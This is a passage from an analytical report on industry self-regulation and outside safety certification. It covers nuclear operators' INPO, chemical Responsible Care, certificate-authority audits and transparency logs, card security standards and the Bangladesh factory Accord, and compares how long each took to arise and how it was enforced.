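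That makes 1988 the best date for when INPO became effective. The case for 1984 is that NEIL began asking for Peach Bottom's inspection reports that year as a condition of insurance, but the insurer's interest was evidently not enough, because the company agreed in November and then let the plant get worse.

### Did INPO make reactors safer?

American plants have had far fewer emergency shutdowns since the 1980s, and by 2010 the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to about a sixth of its 1980s level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power.

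Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on well over one hundred interviews, describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and credits INPO with much of the improvement afterward. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* instead stresses the extra regulation and tougher enforcement that followed. INPO and the stricter regulation came at about the same time, and every American company that runs a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. INPO probably helped, but nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

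On 26 April 1986, a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded and spread radioactive fallout across Europe, a much worse accident than Three Mile Island. Operators then set up the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which World Nuclear News' *INPO chooses new leader* describes as an international version of INPO. WANO is usually dated to May 1989, three years after the explosion. Governments moved faster, agreeing two treaties within five months on warning and helping each other after an accident. They could use the International Atomic Energy Agency, which both sides in the Cold War already belonged to, while the operators had to create a new organisation. WANO, whose members run more than 430 reactors, sends teams to review plants much as INPO does, but cannot close one.

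### A pledge without inspectors

On the night of 2 December 1984, poisonous gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical companies already had a safety pledge. *Responsible Care* (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, 2004) traces it to a one-page statement that the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote in 1979, after a series of accidents abroad had damaged the industry's reputation. Signing was voluntary, and only a dozen companies had signed by 1983. Some others held back because their lawyers feared that a judge would hold the companies to the pledge after an accident.

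Bhopal led the Canadian Chemical Producers' Association to make its safety pledge a condition of membership. Committees of experts then expanded the pledge into six codes with 152 requirements. The programme, called Responsible Care, is usually dated to 1985. Its founders wanted to prevent an accident in Canada and to head off stricter laws that the government was considering.

The American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, says it made Responsible Care compulsory for its members in 1988. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) dates the American programme to October 1989, when the members ratified it.

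The American codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, they required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association could expel a company for ignoring the codes, but it had never done so by the time King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

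### Did members clean up faster?

Since 1987 the US government has required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they release. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants.

A ton of one chemical can do far more harm than a ton of another, so King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each branch of the industry and each year, they then estimated what a plant of a given size would normally release:

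expected emissions = a + b × size + c × size²

A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a high score meant it was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving more weight to larger plants. They then compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year, allowing for differences such as size, starting level of pollution and how well known the company was.

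Members tended to be dirtier than non-members in the same branch when the programme began. From 1990 to 1996 they improved more slowly, by 0.045 points a year. The gap is small, about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' yearly changes, but statistically significant at the 1% level.

King and Lenox also compared each company with itself over time, which removes any fixed difference between members and non-members. The gap was then no longer statistically significant, but this estimate relies only on the few companies that joined or left during those years. The results give no sign that Responsible Care made its members improve faster, and only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

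Total emissions show a similar pattern. After 1990, the rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about 11 percentage points a year, compared with about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, making them look dirtier than they were.

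The study measured everyday pollution because serious accidents are too rare to compare. It therefore cannot show whether Responsible Care made another Bhopal less likely, which was a large part of the program's purpose. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period.

### Outside checks arrive

In Canada, outside checks began in 1994. The association had just reported, relying only on the companies' own accounts, that its established members had carried out 98% of the code requirements. A team of industry experts, a member of the association's advisory panel and a local resident now visited each company. They assessed whether it had a sound management system, but not how well it performed. They were not licensed auditors, and Moffet and colleagues note that some of their criteria were vague.

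Members still broke the law. In a 1995 case, one of them, Tioxide, received the largest penalty a court had ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental laws. The association did ask one company to leave for failing to consult the public as the codes required.

The American association introduced outside certification in 2002, according to Quality Digest, and made it compulsory for members' headquarters and plants. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® 14001 Technical Specification* (2005) lists the requirements for one of the two certificates companies could choose between.

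In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King claims some credit for the change, citing a federal report that said his research with Lenox had a direct role in improving the programme. The research may have helped, but their study noted that the association was already moving towards outside checks. When Lenox presented new results in 2002, an industry representative replied in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a new management system had already replaced the old codes.

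The American Chemistry Council says its members' worker safety record is almost three times better than that of the chemical industry overall. That doesn't prove certification works, because larger companies are more likely to join and may have been safer anyway.

### The delays in both industries

| | US nuclear plants | Canadian chemical plants | US chemical plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-harm delay | 8 to 9 months, from March to December 1979 | At least 72 years, from 1921 to 1994 | At least 80 years, from 1921 to 2002 |
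| Trigger delay | 8 to 9 months, from March to December 1979 | About 10 years, from December 1984 to 1994 | About 17 years, from December 1984 to 2002 |
| Building time | About 8 years, from December 1979 to January 1988 | No clear working date | No clear working date |
| Who runs the scheme | Power companies jointly | Trade association | Trade association, with outside auditors |
| Who pays | Power companies | Member companies | Member companies |

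The chemical figures end with the first outside checks, because a company that grades itself is doing first-party checking. If they ended with the pledge, the trigger delay after Bhopal would be a few weeks in Canada and four or five years in the United States. The first-harm delay starts with the 1921 explosion at Oppau in Germany, which killed more than 500 people, although chemical plants had certainly killed people before that. Government safety inspectors could visit American chemical plants long before 2002, so the table shows how long the industry took to arrange its own outside checks.

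The calculation of the nuclear delay from the first serious harm excludes a January 1961 accident at an Army prototype reactor in Idaho, which killed three operators. Counting that accident would make the delay almost 19 years. Three Mile Island counts as serious harm only because it wrecked an expensive reactor and made many people leave home.

Neither chemical scheme clearly attached serious consequences to failure. The main penalty was expulsion, and an expelled company could go on making chemicals. Coverage was good in Canada, where members had over 90% of manufacturing capacity. In the United States, members made most of the industry's output but owned only about a third of its plants.

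### Why INPO was stricter

According to Rees, nuclear operators were hostages of each other. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them, so careful companies had good reason to worry about careless ones. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, points out that the plants also in effect insured one another under the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear liability.

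But chemical companies also shared a reputation. In the early 1980s Dow Canada found that people living within six kilometres of its plants had specific opinions about the company, while people farther away judged it by the industry's image. Nash found that trade associations imposed environmental codes in industries that the public distrusted. A shared reputation can explain why both industries acted, but not why only the nuclear companies accepted strict inspections.

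In *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, Lenox (2004) notes that when one company's failure harms the whole industry, each company is tempted to do too little and leave the work to the others. In *Policing Pollution*, Cunningham (1994) found a similar problem in Australia's version of Responsible Care.

Nuclear operators could deal with that temptation more easily because there were few enough of them for their chief executives to meet in one room, while the American chemical industry had about 1,500 companies. Regulation also limited competition between power companies, so they could share information more easily. Chemical companies were rivals, and King and Lenox point out that antitrust law often limits the penalties a trade association can impose. The fire-hose manufacturer sued the fire insurers under the same law in 1911 to challenge private certification.

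The biggest difference was that NEIL could raise the premiums of a nuclear company that ignored INPO, and the NRC could close its plant. King and Lenox, drawing on Rees's later work, call the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice shown its assessments to the NRC, which in one case led to a shutdown. If they mean Peach Bottom, they give INPO more credit than Pate did, since he wrote that the shutdown followed reports of sleeping operators. But Peach Bottom supports their wider argument, because the company's managers had resisted INPO's criticism for years, and INPO's warnings brought real change only after the NRC had closed the plant.

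### Secret grades and new companies

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The risk of bias is probably smaller than it was in Gujarat, where each plant chose its own auditor. A power company cannot switch to a more lenient body, and the other members could suffer if INPO overlooked a dangerous plant.

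Secrecy is a more serious problem. INPO does not publish its grades, so people living near Peach Bottom could not have known that the plant had received a 5. Occasionally a grade becomes public, as when the electrical workers' union IBEW reported that Arkansas Nuclear One had earned a 1, two years after reportedly getting a 3. The case for secrecy is that operators are more willing to admit mistakes in private. INPO also meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants. That helps the regulator, but the public still has to trust both organisations.

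Membership is also voluntary, and new companies may not join. In April 2026 Camacho reported that only one of the nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Oklo hoped to join, but an adviser to Aalo Atomics said it was too early to commit fully, partly because it was unclear how INPO's methods would suit small reactors. Many of these companies have never built a reactor, so they have not seen the benefits that older operators describe.

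At the same time, the NRC was planning to inspect existing plants less often. Its chair, Ho Nieh, cited the industry's strong safety culture and told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but INPO's warnings had little effect at Peach Bottom until the NRC stepped in. Insurers may still push the new companies towards INPO, because they use its standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge.

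## Internet security: website certificates and payment cards

Chemical companies had run dangerous plants for decades before their trade associations sent in outside inspectors. The US government, by contrast, began testing the security of computer products in the early 1980s, before insecure ones had done the public much harm, but few buyers outside government cared about the results. Outside checks became hard to avoid only where companies that controlled access to customers required them, as browser makers did for website certificates and card networks did for shops.

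### Government testing in the 1980s

In the late 1960s the US armed forces were moving to large computers that many people used at once, and a user without a security clearance might be able to read another user's secrets. In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) to test commercial products for this danger. The centre published its standard, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983. Lipner, who had reviewed the drafts, tells its history in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

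The standard sorted products into classes. In class C2, users decided who could open their files, and the system recorded what people did. From class B1 upwards, the system also put a secrecy label on each file and stopped users from passing the contents to people without clearance. In class A1, the highest, the manufacturer also had to verify the design mathematically.

The centre's staff expected businesses to want the labels too, but few did. Many commercial users found the focus on secrecy excessive, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). Companies were also starting to connect their computers, and Schaefer's *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* points out that the classes were explicitly for standalone ones. In 1990 Digital Equipment, a large computer maker, cancelled its high-security system because too few customers wanted it.

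Manufacturers also found the verdicts hard to predict. IBM expected a C2 rating for one of its security products but got the lower C1, apparently because a new file could contain data left over from a deleted one. In a 1988 online discussion, an evaluator defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". A vague standard can leave manufacturers almost as uncertain as having no written standard, which was the situation under the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

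The centre completed only 24 evaluations between 1984 and 1991. A 1987 policy with the slogan "C2 by '92" required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the centre completed 17 evaluations in 1994 alone. Manufacturers usually submitted their standard operating systems, so ordinary customers got the C2 features as well. Lipner doubts that this achieved much, because manufacturers might have added the features anyway and, by the late 1990s, evaluated products were evidently faring no better under attack than others. In 2014 the American successor to the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.

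The centre was a certification body that existed before most of the public had anything to lose from insecure computers. But it never certified most commercial software, because only government buyers had to care whether a product passed. Baker, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, calls the whole effort to secure computers through standards and testing "at best a partial success".

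### The Morris worm

On the night of 2 November 1988, a self-copying program now called the Morris worm began to spread across the early internet. By early morning it had infected thousands of computers, according to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress. The first recommendation from a post-mortem on 8 November was a central place where people who ran computers could report problems and get solutions. Communications of the ACM dates the Computer Emergency Response Team, at Carnegie Mellon University, to 14 November, 12 days after the worm appeared.

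The team was set up faster than any certification body in the other industries, but its job was to help people repair their computers during and after an attack. It was not a certification body, because it did not test products against a standard beforehand and could not keep an insecure product off the market. A team like this is also much easier to set up than a certification body. The government gave the job to an institute it already funded, and nobody had to agree on a standard first.

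### What a certificate authority does

A browser that connects to a bank needs a way to tell the bank's website from an impostor's. The website sends the browser a certificate, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A company called a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the name, then issues the certificate and signs it so that any change can be detected. Every browser comes with a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

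Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for any website. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, put the number of authorities at about 600 in 2011. An intruder who broke into any one of them could impersonate any site. A bank therefore gained little by paying for a careful authority, since a thief could attack a careless one instead. Weil's explanation for UL's strictness, that buyers want strict tests because they bear the risk, does not apply here.

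A certificate authority certifies websites, so somebody else has to check the authority. In the 1990s an authority could choose the goals its own auditor tested. On 25 August 2000 the American and Canadian accountants' institutes published a common set of criteria called WebTrust (AICPA 2000). Under WebTrust, an outside auditor, usually from a large accounting firm, examined each authority's security and procedures every year. *Microsoft Chooses WebTrust for Certification Authorities* reports that Microsoft then required a WebTrust or equivalent audit before including an authority in its software.

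### The break-in at DigiNotar

DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, passed its audits. In December 2008, an *Independent Auditors' Report* by De Bruijn (2008) for the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers covered 18 months of DigiNotar's work on one type of certificate and identified a single fault, a missing field that described the customer's business. The report warned that fraud could still occur undetected. ENISA says that an independent auditor also checked the company every year against a European standard.

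The Dutch government had the security firm Fox-IT investigate the intrusion at DigiNotar. Fox-IT's report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), found that an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011, reached the machines that issued certificates on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken automatic test that compared the certificates with office records. It cancelled the false certificates it knew about but did not warn the public.

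It had missed a certificate for Google's websites, which attackers used to intercept the traffic of about 300,000 people, almost all in Iran. The attackers may have collected their email passwords. On 28 August an Iranian internet user asked on a Google help forum why the Chrome browser was blocking Gmail. Chrome checked certificates for Google's own sites against a built-in list, an extra protection that most websites did not have.

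Investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the records. DigiNotar had no antivirus protection and used weak administrator passwords, according to ENISA. Its auditors may well have been honest, unlike many in Gujarat, and still missed these weaknesses. An auditor who visits once a year tests a selection of transactions and relies heavily on the company's own records.

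By 3 September the Dutch government and most browser makers had stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates, and on 20 September a court declared the company bankrupt. Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that the Dutch temporarily could not buy and sell cars or clear goods through customs electronically, because government services had used DigiNotar.

### The common rules of 2012

On 22 November 2011, 86 days after the false Google certificate became public, the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, adopted the first common rules for issuing all types of website certificate. The rules took effect on 1 July 2012.

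The CA/Browser Forum had started work on these rules long before the DigiNotar break-in. It adopted draft 50, according to its *Ballot 62* (2011), and one participant called the work a "multiyear effort" in the forum's announcement (2011). In 2007, the forum had already written stricter rules for Extended Validation, a premium type of certificate used by banks and other prominent sites. DigiNotar's collapse did not cause the wider rules, though it may have hurried the vote on them.

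The CA/Browser Forum could not enforce its own rules. Its *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011) acknowledged that the rules would bind nobody until software makers adopted and enforced them. Browser makers did so by requiring certificate authorities to be audited against the rules. *Certificate Authority Audits and Browser Root Program Requirements* (2013), from the authorities' trade body, the PKI Consortium, calls removal from the browsers' lists of trusted authorities "effectively a death sentence" for an authority's business.

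### How a public log catches a false certificate

More rules and audits might not have saved DigiNotar's victims, since its existing audits had missed the basic faults. Laurie, an engineer at Google, and his colleagues proposed instead to publish every certificate, so that the owner of a website could spot a false one. A Laurie draft of the technical standard dates from about September 2012, a year after DigiNotar went bankrupt. The system, called Certificate Transparency, works like this:

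1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends it to two or more public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits the log's operator to publishing the certificate within a fixed time, probably a day or two at most.
3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate.
4. The browser refuses to connect to a site whose certificate lacks them.
5. The owner of the website watches the logs for its own name and asks the authority to cancel any certificate it did not order.

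With this system in place, if the intruder at DigiNotar had sent the false Google certificate to the logs, Google could have found it within days. If he had not, browsers would have rejected it. Tampering with DigiNotar's records would not have helped, because the logs were on other companies' computers.

A log operator might also be dishonest, so the design lets outsiders check the log itself. It uses a hash function, H, which turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The operator fingerprints each certificate, then fingerprints the results in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four certificates, c1 to c4:

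root = H( H( H(c1), H(c2) ), H( H(c3), H(c4) ) )

To prove that c3 is in the log, the operator supplies the fingerprint of c4 and the joint fingerprint of c1 and c2. Anyone can then recalculate the root and compare it with the one the operator signed. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so a log of a million certificates needs about 20. If the operator later removed c3, the root would no longer match the copies of it that other people had kept. The operator could still show different logs to different people, and Laurie suggests that those people compare roots to catch this.

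### What the logs have caught so far

Google's *Certificate Transparency* policy for Chrome made logging compulsory for Extended Validation certificates from 1 January 2015 and for all certificates issued after 30 April 2018.

On 14 September 2015 Symantec, one of the largest authorities, issued a certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Four days later, *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced that Google had found it through the logs, an early result of the first stage. By contrast, the public learned of the problem at DigiNotar seven weeks after the first false certificate.

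Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates without the knowledge of the websites' owners. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, says Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for website names that nobody had ever registered. Symantec's second search found most of these rather than the logs, because Chrome did not yet require logging for ordinary certificates. Google then ordered Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016.

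Certificate logs expose mistakes only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that belongs to the network company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that outsiders alerted the company only in September 2025, and that it found no evidence of misuse. According to Red Hot Cyber, Cloudflare admitted that it had failed to check the logs properly. Many small websites probably never check them, since even a large internet security company missed certificates for its own address for 18 months.

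### Payment cards

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard had similar power over shops. By January 2000, thieves were stealing card numbers from online shops, and one thief had published thousands from the music seller CD Universe. Visa started a security programme in about 2001, and other networks had their own, so a shop that accepted cards from several networks had to follow several sets of rules. Most accounts date the networks' joint standard, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, to December 2004 and the council that maintains it to September 2006.

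The networks enforce the standard through contracts. A shop needs a bank to process its card payments, and the bank needs the network's permission to do so. If the shop breaks the standard, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the shop or stops processing its payments. The largest shops have a yearly assessment, often by an outside assessor they pay. Most small shops assess themselves with a questionnaire, which is first-party checking.

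Some companies that had passed a security assessment still lost card data. The payment processor Heartland had passed one before it announced a huge theft of card data in January 2009. The retailer Target had passed one only weeks before thieves took about 40 million card numbers in late 2013. After the Heartland theft, Visa argued that no breached company had been following the standard when it was breached. That claim is hard to test, because investigators search much harder after a theft than assessors do before one, and they can find some fault in almost any large company. The two thefts show that passing did not guarantee safety, but not whether the standard made theft less common.

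### Which harm starts the clock

| | First-harm delay | Trigger delay | Building time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing | None: founded in 1981, before the Morris worm of 1988 | No trigger disaster | Never covered most software |
| Audits of certificate authorities | None: founded in August 2000, before the DigiNotar attack of 2011 | No trigger disaster | 11 years 10 months, from August 2000 to July 2012 |
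| Public certificate logs | 3 years 4 months, from August 2011 to January 2015 | 3 years 4 months, from August 2011 to January 2015 | 3 years 4 months, from January 2015 to the end of April 2018 |
| Payment card standard | At least 6 years 8 months, from January 2000 to September 2006 | No single trigger | No clear working date |

For certificates, the delay begins with the interception of Iranians' traffic, which became public on 28 August 2011. In March of that year an intruder had obtained false certificates from another authority, Comodo, but there is no comparable evidence that they were used on a large scale. Nobody has proved that the interception led to any deaths. ENISA cites a security expert who argued that activists had died because of DigiNotar's silence, but gives no evidence. The theft of private messages on this scale still counts as comparable damage.

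The working date for the audits could be much earlier than 2012, because WebTrust had written criteria in 2000 and an authority that failed them could be removed from Microsoft's software soon afterwards. But 2012 is the better date because no common standard covered how authorities should issue ordinary certificates before then. The logs are not strictly a certification body, since publishing something does not certify it. They are dated here from the day Chrome first required them, and their row shows how long the industry took to add a check that could have caught the DigiNotar attack. For payment cards, counting Visa's own programme as the founding would cut the first-harm delay to about a year, while counting from an earlier theft would lengthen it.

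### How fast the browser makers really were

Browser makers could punish a certificate authority without a new law. They already decided which authorities their software accepted, and an update could reach users in every country. Most had dropped DigiNotar by 3 September 2011, but the Dutch telecoms regulator did not end DigiNotar's registration for legally binding signatures until 14 September. Card networks could likewise change their contracts with banks, while a legislature would have had to pass a law and find officials to enforce it.

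They also had their own reasons to act. The false certificates had impersonated Google, and card fraud cost the networks' banks money, as electrical fires had cost insurers. Agreement was easier because there were few of them. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents*, a notice from the Czech academic network, describes the CA/Browser Forum as mainly controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla.

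HARICA's *Issuance of Server TLS Certificates with id-kp-clientAuth KeyPurposeID against CP/CPS* shows how strict enforcement has become. In July 2026 the Greek certificate authority had to cancel certificates within five days because they broke its own published policy. They contained a leftover permission that Chrome's rules no longer allowed. The certificates named the correct websites, but their users still had to replace them.

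Browser makers took much longer to build a new kind of check than to punish an authority. Chrome's general logging rule came 6 years and 8 months after the DigiNotar attack, while Congress required safety reviews of new drugs only 257 days after the elixir deaths. The logging rule took longer partly because Google's engineers had to invent the logs and hundreds of authorities had to change how they issued certificates. Apple's requirement followed in October 2018, according to DigiCert, and Keeler (2025) announced Mozilla's in February 2025 in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*.

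Their power to punish was also weaker against large authorities. Comodo had about a quarter of the world market when it was attacked in March 2011, and ENISA suggested that authorities of that size might be too large to fail, because removing one would break a vast number of websites. Comodo stayed in business, while DigiNotar went bankrupt within a month of the attack on it becoming public.

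## Garment factories after Rana Plaza

Clothing brands had much the same power over factories in Bangladesh as browser makers had over certificate authorities, since a factory without orders soon has to close. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka with five garment factories inside, collapsed and killed 1,134 people. The collapse was a failure of structural engineering, though concrete buildings were not a new technology. Brands had been sending outside auditors into Bangladeshi factories for years, mostly to check how owners treated their workers. A month after the collapse, brands and trade unions signed the Bangladesh Accord, which sent engineers to inspect the factories.

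### The disasters before Rana Plaza

Shortly before 1 a.m. on 11 April 2005, the Spectrum sweater factory, also near Dhaka, collapsed during the night shift. Unions and the factory owners' association later agreed on a list of 64 dead. According to *Spectrum* (2006), a report by the labour-group network Clean Clothes Campaign, the building stood on a former swamp and breached its construction permit. A worker had reported cracks in a wall five days before the collapse, and managers had told him to keep quiet and work. According to Leatherbiz's *ITGLWF*, a union federation alleged that others saw cracks in the supporting columns about 16 hours before the building fell.

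Several of Spectrum's customers belonged to the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), which European retailers had set up in 2003 to audit their suppliers. The audits had not led anyone to fix the building. Within a week of the collapse, the Clean Clothes Campaign called for an independent international body to examine factory safety, but the brands did not create one.

The agreement that eventually did so began with a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory, which killed 21 workers in February 2010. Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network's *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) gives the campaigners' account. Some brands said afterwards that they had noticed the dangers at the factory and stopped ordering from it. They had not warned the other buyers or the authorities, so the factory had kept operating.

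Unions and campaigners wrote a list of safety proposals, and in April 2011, after another fire had killed 29 people, they showed brands and factory owners a draft agreement. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a version in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in September. The agreement would take effect only once four major buyers had joined. Gap had helped write the text but announced in October that it would run its own programme instead.

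On 24 November 2012 a fire killed at least 117 people at the Tazreen Fashions factory, which had no clear exits or external fire escapes. Even after the fire, no third buyer signed, and Walmart, Tesco, Carrefour and Migros proposed a separate, vaguer plan.

### What the auditors at Rana Plaza had checked

In June 2012 an Indian affiliate of TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, which occupied one floor of Rana Plaza. TÜV Rheinland had grown out of a German boiler association, but this was a social audit, ordered by a BSCI member and covering matters such as wages, working hours and child labour.

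The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), a legal campaign group, complained about the audit to a German government office that handles complaints about multinational companies. ECCHR's *More for show than safety* argues that the auditors missed child labour, forced overtime and discrimination against women. It also says they did not question the lack of a valid building permit and described the construction quality as good in their report.

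TÜV Rheinland replies in *Bangladesh* (2018) that the audit did not cover the building's structure and that social auditors have no expertise in structural engineering. The company says the German office agreed in June 2018 that nothing in the audit had contributed to the collapse. The two sides never settled. The OECD's *TÜV Rheinland and European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights*, the official record of the complaint, attributes this to profound differences over how to carry out and improve social audits.

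TÜV Rheinland's defence is convincing about the collapse itself, since a labour auditor could not have calculated how much load a column could bear. But it does not explain why the auditors praised the construction if they were not competent to judge it. If they also missed child labour, that would be a clearer failure, because they were there to look for it.

The Clean Clothes Campaign says that Bureau Veritas, another large inspection company, audited a different factory in Rana Plaza and overlooked several obvious building violations. In Pakistan, the Ali Enterprises factory burned down in September 2012, three weeks after receiving a certificate for good working conditions, and at least 250 workers died.

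ECCHR blames part of the problem on audit firms' financial ties, because the factory or one of its customers hires them. The German office also recommended talks on whether factory owners should pay for audits, according to ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018). But at Phantom Apparel the bigger fault was probably the standard, since even a financially independent auditor could have followed it honestly without looking at the columns.

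### From the collapse to the contract

On 23 April 2013 an engineer saw large cracks in Rana Plaza's columns and urged everyone to leave. The building closed for the day, but workers returned the next morning, and it collapsed soon after they started work. About 2,500 people survived with injuries.

Before the collapse, brands, unions and campaigners had planned to meet in Geneva on 29 April to try to merge their rival safety plans. A committee formed at the meeting could not agree on a joint text. On 5 May the unions issued their own text, which followed the draft that PVH and Tchibo had signed, and asked brands to endorse it by 15 May. H&M, the largest buyer of clothes from Bangladesh, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost 40 companies followed within days. The companies formally signed on 23 May, 29 days after the collapse. Accounts that say the agreement took three weeks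 are counting to the 15 May deadline.

The draft saved a great deal of time because brands and unions had already argued over inspectors, publication and arbitration. In May they only had to settle details. For example, the brands asked for a programme of five years instead of two, and they no longer had to move orders from a rejected factory to another one in Bangladesh.

Buying power was also concentrated. Thousands of factories made clothes in Bangladesh, but a few dozen foreign companies could reach well over a thousand of them through their orders, without waiting for a new law. No one had to research the cause of the collapse first, as the Franklin Institute had with boiler explosions. Cracks had been visible in the building the day before it fell, so engineers could start looking for similar ones straight away.

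The brands had refused to sign five months earlier, after the Tazreen fire, even though the same conditions were in place. The draft agreement was ready, the same companies held the buying power, and Tazreen's missing exits were as easy to understand as Rana Plaza's cracked column. The main difference was that almost ten times as many people died at Rana Plaza. The brands probably judged that customers would no longer accept private programmes that had failed so visibly.

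### How the Accord worked

The Accord was a contract between the brands, two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its steering committee, and the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, chose a neutral chair. If the committee could not settle a dispute, either side could take it to arbitration, and a court could enforce the arbitrator's decision.

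Each brand had to disclose all its supplier factories in Bangladesh. The Accord's engineers inspected them for fire, electrical and structural dangers. The first structural check was a one-day visual inspection. If it revealed a possible weakness, the factory had to hire a structural engineer to test the concrete, calculate the loads and plan any strengthening work, which took about 45 days for a whole building.

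The owner and the brands then wrote a repair plan with a deadline for each item, and the Accord's chief safety inspector had to approve it. The Accord published the plan and the inspection reports on its website, whereas INPO, the American nuclear operators' institute, never publishes its grades. Publication meant that a brand could no longer discover a danger and leave quietly, as some had at Garib & Garib.

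A factory that fell behind first got a warning from the Accord, then one from its customers. If it still did not cooperate, every brand in the Accord had to stop buying from all of that supplier's factories. The brands had cut off seven suppliers by November 2015 and 71 by April 2017.

By April 2017 the engineers had found 39 buildings at severe and imminent risk of structural failure. The Accord referred these to a panel of four engineers, two of them from the Bangladeshi side. The panel could overturn a recommendation to evacuate only if all four agreed.

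### How many repairs the factories finished

The Accord had inspected its first 1,100 factories by September 2014, 16 months after the signing. Most did not match their structural drawings, according to the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2016), and just over 10% had to remove weight such as stored goods or water tanks immediately.

Repairs took much longer. These figures come from that report, from the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), and from the *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026) by the RMG Sustainability Council, which later took over the inspections.

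| Date | Faults found so far | Inspectors had confirmed the repair | Confirmed, or reported by the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2015 | 95,293 | 21% | 50% |
| 1 April 2017 | 126,560 | 64% | 74% |
| 30 June 2026 | 156,325 | 81% | 88% |

The total kept rising because new factories joined and engineers found new faults on return visits. As the last two columns show, about 23% of the repairs that factories reported were missing or inadequate when inspected. A scheme that relied on the factories' own reports, as the American chemical industry's did in the 1990s, would have counted those repairs as finished.

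Almost every factory missed its deadlines. In April 2017, 1,360 were behind schedule and only 61 had fixed everything from the first inspection. A factory counted as behind schedule if even one item was late. Structural faults, the kind that had destroyed Rana Plaza almost four years earlier, were the least likely to have been fixed. Factories had fixed or reported fixing 58% of the original structural faults, compared with 89% of the electrical ones.

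Structural work was slow partly because few local engineers could do the assessments. A factory usually needed four to six rounds of review before it could start strengthening its building.

### Who paid for the repairs

Cost was probably another reason for the delay. The brands financed the inspections, but the Accord did not make them pay for repairs directly. They promised to pay prices that would let factories afford to be safe, and they could help with loans, investment or direct payments. They also promised to keep ordering from their larger suppliers for at least two years, where this was commercially viable.

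The promise of prices that left enough money for safety was difficult to enforce because such a price is hard to define. Factory owners, by contrast, had dated lists of repairs and could lose all their main customers if they didn't make them. By November 2015 factories and brands had confirmed 1,020 finance plans, but a plan could leave the owner to pay the whole bill. The Accord began a direct financial support programme only as it entered its last year, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh*.

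### Boilers and the handover

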